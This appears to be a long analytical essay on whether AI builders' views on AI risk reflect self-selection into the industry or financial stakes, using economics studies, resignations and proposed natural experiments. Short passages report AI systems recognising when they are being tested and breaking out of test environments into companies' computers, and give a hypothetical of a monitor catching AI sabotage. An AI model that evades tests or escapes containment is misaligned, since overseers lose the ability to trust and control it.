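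A similar process could affect what the public hears from AI companies. An employee who loses confidence in her employer's safety work might move to another project and stop discussing safety, leaving her more hopeful colleagues to speak for the company. A confidential survey of all staff would still include her views, but they would be missing from a collection of public statements.

Stock analysts have financial incentives to be optimistic, even if selection also plays a part. Hong and Kubik's 2003 study points out that investment banks want optimistic forecasts when they first sell a company's shares to the public, because they can then charge more for them. Stockbrokers want optimistic forecasts because these bring in new buyers, while few investors are willing to bet against a share. The study found that in the late 1990s, analysts' career rewards came to depend less on accuracy and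 more on optimism.

Rewards for optimism may lead some analysts to talk themselves into it and others to publish forecasts they don't believe. Rewards can also act through selection. If optimistic analysts get the best jobs, the top of the profession will fill with optimists even if no individual ever changes. Comparing senior and junior analysts would then make it look as if success had altered their judgement.

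Michaely and Womack found in 1999 that analysts were more optimistic about their own bank's clients than analysts at other banks were. Pressure from the bank could explain this, but so could selection, because a company might hire a bank whose analysts already liked it. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm later tested for selection and found that favourably biased recommendations did not improve a bank's chances of winning a company's business, which makes pressure from the bank a more likely explanation.

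An analyst's recommendation is a poor measure of what the analyst believes. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) approached this problem in the housing market by studying the homes that managers in housing finance bought for themselves. Someone who privately expects a crash has good reason not to buy a larger house at the top of the market, so personal purchases can help to separate sincere belief from salesmanship. They can't show when the belief began, since a manager who bets his savings on rising prices may already have been an optimist when the bank hired him.

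A comparable test for AI builders would be whether employees keep shares they are free to sell. But this would mainly measure optimism about capabilities, because someone who expects AI to be both profitable and dangerous might also keep their shares.

### Scientists who judge the hazards of their own field

The professions most like AI building are those whose members assess dangers that their own field may create. Slovic and colleagues surveyed toxicologists, Barke and Jenkins-Smith surveyed scientists about nuclear waste, and Kvakkestad and colleagues surveyed scientists who work on genetically modified crops. These researchers compared the answers by employer or source of funding. Their surveys measured the relevant kind of belief, but they cannot establish what causes any difference in answers between employers.

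If scientists at chemical companies rate a pesticide as safer than university scientists do, self-selection could explain the difference as easily as pay could. Comparing scientists who have company funding with those who don't has the same problem, because companies choose which research to support and scientists choose where to apply. Adjusting for age, sex and training doesn't help much, since these don't show what a scientist believed before taking the job or funding.

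The two groups may also see different evidence. A company toxicologist might mostly test products at the doses people encounter, while an academic studies unusual cases of harm. They could disagree about the average danger because each generalises from her own work. This would be an effect of the job, but paying the company scientist a fixed salary from an independent body would not change it.

A survey of this kind can still put an upper limit on the job's effect. If selection and the job both make company scientists more optimistic, neither effect can be larger than the gap between them and university scientists. For example, if company scientists put a risk at 10% and university scientists put it at 15%, the job accounts for at most 5 points. But the job's effect could be larger than the gap if worried people join to make the products safer, because selection would then hide part of it.

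Following scientists who change employer would be better, but researchers would need to survey them several times, starting well before the move, to see whether their views were already shifting. A scientist who gradually becomes less worried about pesticides may start looking for a job in industry as a result. If she answers only one survey two years before the move and another a year after it, the new job will appear to have caused the change that led her to apply.

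### What makes one explanation stronger?

One possible rule is that selection determines people's traits and values, while the job changes their judgements about particular questions. The studies fit this rule only partly:

| Group | Outcome | Difference before entry? | Change afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granada economics students | Compassion | Yes | None found |
| German soldiers | Agreeableness | Yes, in two samples | Small, in one sample |
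| Massachusetts economics students | Opinion of markets | Yes, large | None found in one semester |
| Granada economics students | Whether benefits discourage work | None found | Probably |
| Teach For America teachers | What teachers can achieve | Not measured | Yes |

Traits changed little, as the rule predicts. Beliefs are harder to classify, because the students in Massachusetts had firm opinions about markets before the course, while those in Granada seem to have learned what to think about unemployment benefits. The difference may be how much thought people had already given the subject, since a job can shape a belief most easily when the recruit doesn't yet have one. Someone can form a view of markets from politics and family life, but few 18-year-olds have considered how benefits affect the supply of labour.

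Time and personal experience probably matter too. The teachers spent two years in the classroom, where their pupils' progress bore directly on the survey questions. A semester of microeconomics is much shorter and gives students little first-hand evidence about how people behave. The entrepreneurs in the British survey were more optimistic before they started and seemed to become more so afterwards, and they too had spent at least a year in business.

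Ambiguous evidence strengthens both explanations, but the models described earlier suggest that it increases the effect of motives more than the effect of selection. If a fixed share of people join, the effect of selection grows in proportion to the spread of their estimates, while in Mayraz's theory the effect of having a stake grows with the square of the person's uncertainty.

Suppose that selection raises employees' average forecast of their AI company's revenue growth by 12 percentage points, and that owning shares raises it by 2. If the disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty both double, selection adds 24 points and owning shares adds 8. Selection is still the larger influence, but owning shares accounts for a quarter of the total instead of a seventh.

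Forecasters have less room for bias when their audience can check their forecasts. Ljungqvist and colleagues found that between 1994 and 2000, banks' interests had less influence on analysts' recommendations when large institutional investors followed the shares closely. Those investors could spot a bad recommendation and remember who had made it. An AI company's customers can check its claims about software, but not its claims about safety.

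An engineer was therefore probably enthusiastic about technology in general before she took her job, but her opinion of her employer's safety methods is more likely to come from the job. This is especially so if she first heard of those methods after she was hired and now discusses them every day with the people who invented them.

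## What do careers and resignations at AI companies show?

Nobody has studied AI builders the way Mo and Conn studied teachers, but some builders have left a public record of their beliefs. A few founders have discussed the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and several researchers have explained why they joined a company or quit. With these records, we can follow one person's beliefs through changes of wealth and employer, which we can't do with a single survey. But the records come from a few unusually outspoken people, and we don't know what those people would have believed in another career.

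### Founders' statements over time

If a financial stake makes founders complacent, their estimates of the danger from AI should fall as their companies become more valuable. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, when DeepMind was still a tiny start-up, he named AI as his number one risk for the century. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2023 Legg signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His estimate could have changed a lot within his wide 2011 range, but he plainly did not become dismissive of the risk.

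Legg's forecast for capabilities also hardly changed. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he still gave that date in 2023. He already owned part of DeepMind in 2011, so the interview can't show what he believed before he had a stake. But he was very optimistic about capabilities before his shares were worth much, which is consistent with self-selection.

Sam Altman published two essays on superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, several months before he co-founded OpenAI. He called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and wanted governments to regulate it. In 2023 he signed the same statement as Legg. He sounded more optimistic in 2025, when he wrote an essay about a gentle transition to superintelligence and told the US Senate that requiring government approval before companies release a system would be disastrous. In September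 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Altman moved further towards optimism than the other founders compared here, although he had told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Running the company gave him other reasons to sound hopeful, including a constant need to raise money. His policy advice changed more than his stated view of the danger and roughly followed the political mood in Washington, so it may be weak evidence of his private beliefs.

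Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at between 10 and 25% in 2023, and at 25% in 2025. If anything, he became slightly more worried while Anthropic's value soared. Mayraz's theory would predict the opposite. In the earlier example, a stake of 1.10 lowered an employee's log-odds of catastrophe by 1.33. Suppose that Amodei's shares became ten times as valuable between the two estimates. For someone whose wealth is nearly all in shares, this adds about ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to the stake, so his log-odds should fall by

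2.30 × 1.33 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 2.78.

Starting from 17.5%, the middle of his first range, he should have said 1.3% in 2025.

AI also improved greatly in those two years, which could have raised his estimate and hidden the influence of his shares. But if the shares influenced him as much as the example assumes, he would have believed the risk was 84% had their value stayed the same. A few researchers give figures that high, but it is more likely that his shares affected him much less than the example assumes, or that he does not say what he believes.

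Amodei may not keep most of the money. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In Mayraz's theory, this reduces a founder's stake by less than 80%. A founder with $1 million outside the company and $2 billion in shares has a stake of ln 2,001 ≈ 7.60. If he expects to keep only $400 million of the shares, his stake is ln 401 ≈ 5.99, about a fifth smaller. If he also cares a great deal about the causes he plans to fund, the pledge reduces his interest in the share price even less.

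Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, finds it odd that the heads of AI companies admit the danger. Writing as sjadler, he observes that denying it would serve them better if they only wanted to avoid restrictions, and that energy companies delayed action on climate change by denying that it was a real concern. He suspects that the AI executives may be taking a position in between, conceding a large risk while insisting that any assessment of it be "evidence-based". Their statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth makes people unable to see a danger, but fit well with the idea that it makes them slow to act on one.

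### Founders who were worried from the start

Several founders started AI companies because of their fears and their distrust of an existing developer. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared what DeepMind might do. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI after disagreements with its leaders, many of them about safety, and started Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

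These founders were optimistic about their own companies without being optimistic about safety in general. A founder who thinks that AI will arrive anyway only has to believe that

risk without her company − risk with her company > 0.

Someone who thinks their company would cut AI risk from 50% to 49% has the same reason to start it as someone who thinks it would cut the risk from 5% to 4%. This kind of selection therefore doesn't keep worried people out, but it favours people who overestimate what their own company will achieve.

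Suppose that a new company would raise the risk by one percentage point by making other companies hurry. Suppose also that potential founders' estimates of this effect are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two points. About 31% of them will wrongly conclude that the company would reduce the risk, by an average of 1.3 points. They can make this mistake without owning shares, and knowing more about the general dangers of AI would not correct it.

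Employees reason the same way. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* thinks it can be sensible to keep a careful company in business, since a less careful one might take its place. But the commenter is uneasy that so many people at different AI companies believe theirs is the careful one.

### Who refuses to join?

An OpenAI employee replied to the same essay with an account of who works there. The employee appears to be Leo Gao, who later called for competitors to coordinate, because another participant in the discussion, VojtaKovarik, thanks "leogao" for his views. According to Gao, many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Those who join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave, largely for that reason. He guesses that the vast majority of his colleagues do not take the risk of extinction seriously, and that most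 may not really take human-level AI seriously either.

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a reader called it insane, though not surprising, that most of the staff did not take seriously what their own bosses kept saying in public. Gao replied that this was normal, since for most people a job is just a job, and the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinion on the future of delivery drones. Another reader objected that OpenAI had not started out that way. That reader argued that a company in effect filters out the most worried people when they stay away as applicants or feel sidelined as staff.

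Both explanations could be right. If worried people stay away, recruits will include some optimists and many people who have never formed a view. People in the second group can say the risk is low without wishful thinking or bad faith. The effect of pay is probably easiest to find among them.

Outsiders can strengthen this selection. The forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* urges 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to reduce large risks, to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies. It cites OpenAI's legal agreements with departing staff and former employees' doubts about its safety culture. If 80,000 Hours agreed, the applicants most likely to be worried would be kept away, and OpenAI's staff would become more optimistic on average.

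Gao's account also limits what departures can explain. He says that OpenAI about doubled in size every year he was there, and in such a company hiring matters far more than resignations. Suppose that 1,000 employees put the risk of catastrophe at 10% on average, calculated in log-odds, and that 50 of them, who put it at 50%, resign. The average among the rest is 9.0%. If the company then hires 1,000 people who put the risk at 3%, the average drops to 5.2%. Hiring would cause most of the total drop, even though the resignations would make the news.

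He is less convinced that money drives the people at the top. He thinks many senior staff want to achieve something great, enjoy writing code or like being part of something important. In his view, very capable people who care mostly about money tend to quit after a few years to retire or start a company. If so, the people who stay longest tend to care less about pay, but they also own the most shares. A researcher who compared their beliefs with those of newer colleagues could easily misjudge how much equity influences what people believe.

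### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large AI model. In his resignation notice, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

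*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left after four months, forfeiting his equity because none of an employee's shares vest until six months have passed. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But his warning still went against his financial interest, because he owned equity in OpenAI that would lose value if governments responded by restricting AI.

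The amount he gave up is not public, but an example shows how strong the incentive to wait could be. Suppose a researcher is due $8 million in shares over four years, and the first eighth vests after six months. If he resigns after four months, he loses $1 million that he would have earned by working two more. Someone who already planned to leave and cared only about money would stay until those shares vested.

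Coxon's case therefore shows that someone with a large financial incentive can still become uneasy and even quit. It can't show that pay had no influence on him. He came across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a well-known book on the dangers of AI, while still at school, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), and then spent three years making AI more capable. His job may have eased his worries for some of that time, or the danger may have seemed distant until he saw how the latest systems behaved. He told Mills that AI systems now know when researchers are testing them, and that he left because of the combination of harder-to-monitor systems and pressure to win. Without a yearly record of his estimates, we cannot tell whether pay ever lowered them.

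*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports the researcher's view that OpenAI's staff had not deeply understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks well but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. His description of OpenAI resembles Gao's. Both companies give their staff valuable equity, so if equity alone determined beliefs about safety, the two workforces should think alike. The difference points to who joined each company and what their colleagues told them. However, one man's impression of two large companies is weak evidence, and he had only four months to form his view of Anthropic.

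It is also unclear whether Coxon's departure left Anthropic with a more optimistic staff. Resignations have that effect only if the people who leave are more worried than those who stay, and several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and concludes that the dispute was never about the facts. Coxon and Amodei seem to have disagreed about what someone who believes in the danger should do. People may therefore resign because they trust the company less or are less willing to take part, which would leave the average estimate of risk among staff almost unchanged.

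### Leaving with vested shares

Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. These cases are weaker evidence than Coxon's of what people will give up. One employee might worry about safety but wait for her shares to vest, while another starts to worry only once she has hers. Both would leave at the same time and might give the same reasons, but pay delayed the first employee's departure and may have shaped the second's beliefs.

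Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recounts that Hinton had once thought general AI was decades away but had since shortened his estimate, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20%. He seems to have changed his mind while still at Google, so his employment did not prevent it. But he was 75 by then and already celebrated, so he had less to lose than most of his colleagues.

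Daniel Kokotajlo's case is a better test because his vested shares were also at risk. He had published a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, and he left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Under OpenAI's paperwork at the time, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release that included a promise not to criticise the company. If they didn't sign, OpenAI could cancel even their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and wrote on LessWrong that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

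This stake was very large relative to his wealth. In Mayraz's theory, losing 85% of one's wealth corresponds to ln(1/0.15) ≈ 1.90, compared with 1.10 for the employee in the earlier example. Yet he remained one of the most worried people in the field. He had studied the subject before he joined, which also fits the suggestion that a job influences people least when they arrive with firm views.

He kept the equity in the end. In a statement quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. But Kokotajlo had to decide without that assurance, so his refusal shows how much he was prepared to lose.

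The exit terms also make it hard to interpret what other people said when they left. When Sutskever left in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial", in an announcement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI*. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike, who had led the same safety team and resigned at almost the same time, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They may really have disagreed, or Sutskever may have been polite about a company he co-founded. When critics stand to lose their shares, praise from people who leave is weak evidence of what they believe, whether or not a particular person signed the terms.

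Leike's complaint was about his employer. OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured, and the promise was key to recruiting many of the researchers. Summarising an interview with former team member Leopold Aschenbrenner, thezvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI broke the promise. People who joined because they trusted it could lose faith in the company without changing their estimate of the danger from AI. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which suggests that he still thought a company building advanced AI could be a good place to work on safety.

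Other people who left gave similar reasons. The Jerusalem Post reports that Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found that its teams had become more isolated and that it was harder to influence the technology's direction. According to Fortune (2025), Adler said after he left that the whole industry was stuck in a "really bad equilibrium", in which even a developer that wants to be responsible must keep up with rivals who cut corners.

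These accounts support selection after entry, since worried people did leave. But newspapers mostly report departures that come with a warning. A researcher who leaves quietly because she is bored, or who becomes less worried and stays, has no reason to announce it. An employee whose views changed because she owns shares would probably not know that was the reason. A collection of public resignations will therefore include people who resisted the influence of pay, but almost never people who gave in to it.

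### Worried employees who stay

Some builders voice serious fears while keeping their jobs. Nolan reports that after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe. In a series of video testimonials that The Jerusalem Post describes, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". The non-profit Palisade Research, which worries about the same dangers, collected the testimonials, so they could not be a fair sample of employees even if every speaker was sincere.

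If Hubinger and Nanda own shares in their employers, as such staff usually do, these estimates disprove the claim that a large stake always makes people think AI is safe. They do not disprove a smaller effect. Suppose that a builder says 10% and that pay has shifted her log-odds by some amount. The table works back to the estimate she would have given without it:

| Size of the shift in log-odds | Comparable to | Estimate without the shift |
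|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | The wheat experiment | 11% |
| 0.43 | The largest result for forensic experts | 15% |
| 1.33 | The full stake in the example from Mayraz's theory | 30% |

None of the figures in the last column is absurd for someone who chose to work on AI safety. Even a builder who sounds alarmed may be less alarmed than she would have been in another job.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reports. Senior staff generally own more shares, so the simplest version of the pay explanation predicts that they would be less concerned. Akerlof and Dickens's theory fits better, since it predicts more complacency among junior staff. Selection could also explain the pattern, since Anthropic's earliest recruits joined when it was small and best known for its concern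 about safety. Marks did not publish any figures, and senior staff may seem more concerned only because they are freer to talk.

More shares also don't necessarily mean a larger stake. A newcomer with $100,000 in savings and $2 million in unvested shares has a stake of ln 21 ≈ 3.04, while a veteran who has banked $100 million from selling shares and still holds another $100 million in shares has a stake of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If people judge money relative to what they already have, the newcomer has the stronger motive to believe that all will be well.

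Wealth can also make it easier to speak openly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff has driven pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that their scarcity gives them enormous leverage over their employers. They repeatedly oppose company strategy in public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Very high pay might therefore bias beliefs towards optimism while freeing people to say what they believe, and a study of public statements would reflect both effects.

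Employees' freedom to dissent has limits. OpenAI fired three employees in early October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi treats as a sign of how much dissent OpenAI will tolerate. At Anthropic, by contrast, an employee who warned of extinction in September was saying something close to what the chief executive had said. Employees who agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company gave up less than if they had left with him, so their agreement is weaker evidence of conviction.

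People can also accept a very bleak forecast and keep working on AI. Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, expects nearly everyone on Earth to become permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. In an interview quoted in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), he said that people should be angry at him and everyone else developing AI, but that he lived in a bubble and would not meet them. If his salary or surroundings have affected him, they seem to have done less to change his forecast than to change how much it troubles him.

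### Natural experiments

Individual stories can't show how much pay affects optimism on average. But AI companies keep changing their employees' financial stakes on dates and by rules that individual employees don't control. Researchers could use these changes to measure this effect if the companies allowed regular, anonymous surveys.

Vesting dates would help to separate two motives. An employee must stay in her job until her first shares vest, but after that she keeps them even if she resigns. What the shares would be worth if AI goes well barely changes between the day before vesting and the day after, so Mayraz's theory predicts almost no change in her beliefs. If she instead believed that AI was safe in order to stay with a clear conscience, her estimate of the danger might rise once she could leave without losing those shares. Researchers would compare employees who pass the date in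 a given month with colleagues whose dates fall later, because both groups hear the same news. They would also have to keep surveying people who resign, or the results would leave out the most worried.

Such a study would need a large company. If individual answers change by a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds between surveys for unrelated reasons, reliably detecting an average shift of 0.1 would require

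2 × (2.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 390

people in each group. Combining several months of vesting dates would make this possible at the larger AI companies, but not for the few hundred researchers whose views matter most.

Share sales should have a much larger effect. Private companies occasionally let employees sell some of their shares, often to outside investors, at a fixed price. For the employee in the earlier example, with $2 million in shares and $1 million elsewhere, selling reduces the amount at risk and also makes her richer whatever happens. Ignoring tax, and assuming that the evidence supports a 10% risk, Mayraz's theory predicts:

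| Share of her holding sold | Remaining stake | Believed risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 2.9% |
| A quarter | 0.69 | 4.6% |
| Half | 0.41 | 6.4% |
| All | 0 | 10% |

Employees who choose to sell their shares may already have lost confidence in the company, so comparing them with employees who keep theirs would be misleading. If a company lets only employees with at least two years' service sell, researchers could make a more useful comparison between those just above and just below the cutoff. Mo and Conn compared applicants to Teach For America in this way.

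Companies would have to apply the rule without favouritism. Stein-Perlman notes that OpenAI was asked whether it would give up any power to bar critics from these sales. The company replied only that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Employees who suspect that their opinions affect whether they can sell may hide their fears until the sale is over. Their answers would then change even if their beliefs had not.

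Public listings will allow a similar test on a larger scale. Anthropic filed publicly for a listing on 26 October 2026, while Nolan reported in September that OpenAI's had slipped towards 2027. If Anthropic's employees can sell their shares freely before OpenAI's, researchers could compare how the two workforces' estimates change around the time sales begin. This comparison would remove most of the effect of general AI news, but not the effects of news about one company or of the listing itself. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, and reading this in the prospectus might make some employees more worried.

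The months before the listing show why a comparison group is necessary. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and by September Nolan reported that the listing could value it at almost twice as much. Employees' stakes became much more valuable in that time, yet the employees seemed to become more worried. But during the summer, AI systems broke out of test environments and into real companies' computers, which would have alarmed even people who owned no shares.

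Moves between companies would be the best way to study loyalty to an employer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026, and Coxon had moved the same way. Both companies gain if AI sells well, so a move should change a person's opinion of which company is safer much more than her opinion of AI in general. Researchers could ask people to rank the companies several times before and after they switch. Someone who gradually comes to prefer Anthropic and then joins it shows selection, while someone whose ranking of it jumps only after she arrives has probably been influenced by the job.

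Most people who change jobs choose their new employer, so even a sudden change in their views could have another cause, such as a quarrel with a manager. Acquisitions would avoid much of this problem. When an AI company buys a start-up, most of the start-up's engineers get a new employer and new shares that they did not choose. If two companies bid for the start-up and one narrowly wins, slightly different bids would have given the staff a stake in the other company. If the staff then came to rate the winner as the safer of the two, their earlier preferences could not easily explain it. Researchers could then check whether the engineers who received the most shares changed their ranking more than those who received mainly cash.

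## How far should builders' judgments be discounted, and their critics'?

Until somebody runs studies like these, anyone who hears a builder say that AI is safe has to decide how much to believe without knowing what produced the opinion. The listener should ask who chose not to build AI if the cause is selection, or what the speaker owns and what he thought before he owned it if the cause is pay.

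### When the doubters are missing

In the joining example, people take the job only if they put the risk of catastrophe below 5%. Everyone who joins would therefore agree that the risk is below 5% whatever the evidence supported, so hearing this from a thousand employees is no more informative than hearing it from one.

Their average estimate does depend on the evidence, but only weakly:

| Warranted risk | Candidates who join | Their average estimate |
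|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 2% | 3.5% |

The warranted risk varies tenfold in this table, while the average estimate less than doubles. The share of candidates who join falls from 70% to 2%, so a listener can learn much more from how many turn the job down than from the opinions of those who accept. To fill 1,000 posts, the company would have to make about 1,400 offers if the warranted risk were 3%, and about 4,400 if it were 10%.

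Someone who knew exactly how selection worked could calculate the risk the evidence supports from the employees' average estimate alone, but a mistake about the selection would make the answer badly wrong. If the evidence supported 3% and a company hired people regardless of their views, its staff would average 3%, almost the same as the 2.9% that strong selection produces when the evidence supports 10%.

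It is safer to question the people who refused as well. When the warranted risk is 10%, they give an average of 14%. Weighting the two groups by their size, in log-odds, recovers the right figure:

0.23 × (−3.52) + 0.77 × (−1.81) ≈ −2.20, or 10%.

Real refusals are harder to interpret. If the warranted risk is 3% but two thirds of the willing candidates decline because of the hours or the commute, about 23% still accept. The same share would accept if the risk were 10% and nobody declined for those reasons. Higher pay also changes the refusal rate, and people who never apply aren't counted in it. Even a refusal rate free of these problems would not reveal a mistake that all the candidates share.

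### When the speaker has a stake

If pay has changed builders' beliefs, the discount should grow with the stake. In the example based on Mayraz's theory, an employee with half the full stake puts the risk at 5.4%, and one with the full stake puts it at 2.9%. Their log-odds are −2.86 and −3.53, so the additional half stake lowers the log-odds by 0.67. Adding 0.67 to the first employee's log-odds removes the effect of the half stake and gives −2.19, or a 10% risk, as the estimate of someone with no stake. But this correction is too large if the second employee asked for more shares because she was already more optimistic.

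A builder's estimate of AI risk from before she had any stake is usually a better guide than her current one, as long as the listener allows for later news. Suppose she put the risk at 10% before joining and puts it at 5% now, while similar people who stayed out have gone from 10% to 8%. News probably explains the fall to 8%. The further fall to 5% came from the job, and the listener should treat it with suspicion, though the builder may have learned something there that outsiders don't know.

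Employees' views from before they took the job don't correct for self-selection, because an optimist who joined with a risk estimate of 3% already held that view. Someone who suspects both causes could use these earlier views to remove the effect of the job, then compare them with the views of people who turned down such jobs.

Neither self-selection nor pay easily explains why some employees become more alarmed after they join. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought that AI's power was dangerously outgrowing human control. In *AI*, a newsletter post about Mills's report, Parekh (2026) adds that some of the debate inside the companies is about whether to train new models at all.

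Such warnings go against the speakers' financial interest in releasing products, so they deserve more weight than reassurance from the same people. They should still be discounted somewhat. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and the most worried employees have the strongest reason to talk to a journalist. An employee who calls an unreleased model too powerful to sell is also telling investors that it is very capable.

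### How much more do builders know?

Discounting builders' judgments too heavily may throw away real information. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, tried to measure the advantage insiders have. Buck, a safety researcher outside the companies, guesses that access to one company's secrets would help him about as much as knowing today what he will otherwise know in 2.5 months. The median answer from company staff he asked was similar. Buck is unusually well connected, so an ordinary outsider is further behind.

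In his view, the most useful secrets concern how companies train their current models to behave, what goes wrong, and how they deal with it. Some employees he knows changed their views on the danger moderately after learning such details, while others say the details made little difference. Early knowledge of what new models can do matters less to him, although employees have sometimes had it long before the public. OpenAI, for example, finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

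Recent events are consistent with builders knowing about new capabilities before outsiders do, but only temporarily. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that unreleased models found a theoretical attack on a type of encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Employees had hinted at discoveries in vague social media posts before the company published anything, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, and outsiders found out soon afterwards.

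This suggests a way to check whether private information explains a gap in opinion. If builders say 3% and outsiders say 10% because builders have seen results that will soon be public, outsiders should move towards 3% within a few months. If the gap lasts for years, either the information never comes out or something else explains it. Buck and Anders expect builders' lead in information to grow if one company pulls far enough ahead to keep its best models to itself, so the check may stop working when it matters most.

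Some knowledge can't be published. In a reply to *How useful is the information you get*, one reader pointed out that insiders run their own experiments and learn more from them than they would from reading the results. The reader also thought a job could make people less well informed, since employees who are sure their company has the answer may ignore outside research. A builder's confidence can therefore reflect both better evidence and inattention to outside research.

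### Why a belief's origin does not refute it

All these discounts apply when a listener takes someone's word, but they don't apply in the same way to an argument the listener can check. Suppose an engineer with $2 million in shares reports that a new monitoring method catches 95 of 100 attempts by an AI system to sabotage its task. If an independent team repeats the test and gets the same result, her shares are no longer a reason to doubt it, even if they were what made her look for good news.

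Her motives still matter because they may have affected what she left out. She may have run four tests and reported only the best result, or never thought of the test that the method would fail. Checking the published argument doesn't reveal such omissions, so the listener also needs to look for missing evidence, and should look harder when the speaker has a large stake or has worked only with people who agree with her.

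Few claims about catastrophe are this easy to check, so listeners still have to rely partly on trust, and the speaker's history remains relevant.

### Critics choose their work too

People who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Suppose that an institute campaigning against the danger attracts only people who put the risk above 20%, and that estimates are spread as in the joining example:

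| Warranted risk | Candidates who join the institute | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 26% |
| 10% | 21% | 31% |
| 30% | 71% | 41% |

The institute's staff would sound alarmed in every row. A listener can't solve the problem by taking the midpoint between their estimate and the builders', either. The midpoint in log-odds is about 8% when the warranted risk is 3%, and 14% when it is 30%, so she would reach a similar conclusion in two very different situations.

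Critics can have a stake as well. A researcher whose institute exists to prevent an AI catastrophe could lose her income and standing if donors stopped worrying. This gives her a motive to keep believing that her work is necessary, much as a builder has a motive to believe that hers is harmless. The views she held before she took the job are again the better guide. Her stake is usually smaller than a builder's because it rarely includes valuable shares. Safety researchers at AI companies may feel both pressures.

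### Selection and persuasion at Harvard

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 provides some evidence on how selection and persuasion combine among people who worry about AI. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

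Before Soares spoke, their average estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 averaged 16.2% on a similar question. AI Impacts notes that nearly everyone in that survey answered at least one question about extinction, so the lower figure does not come from a small group who chose to answer.

After the event, the audience's average was 56.9%, which was 40.7 points above the researchers' average. The gap had been 34.3 points before the talk, about five sixths of its final size. Selection may not explain all of that earlier gap, because people answering the Harvard question were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers.

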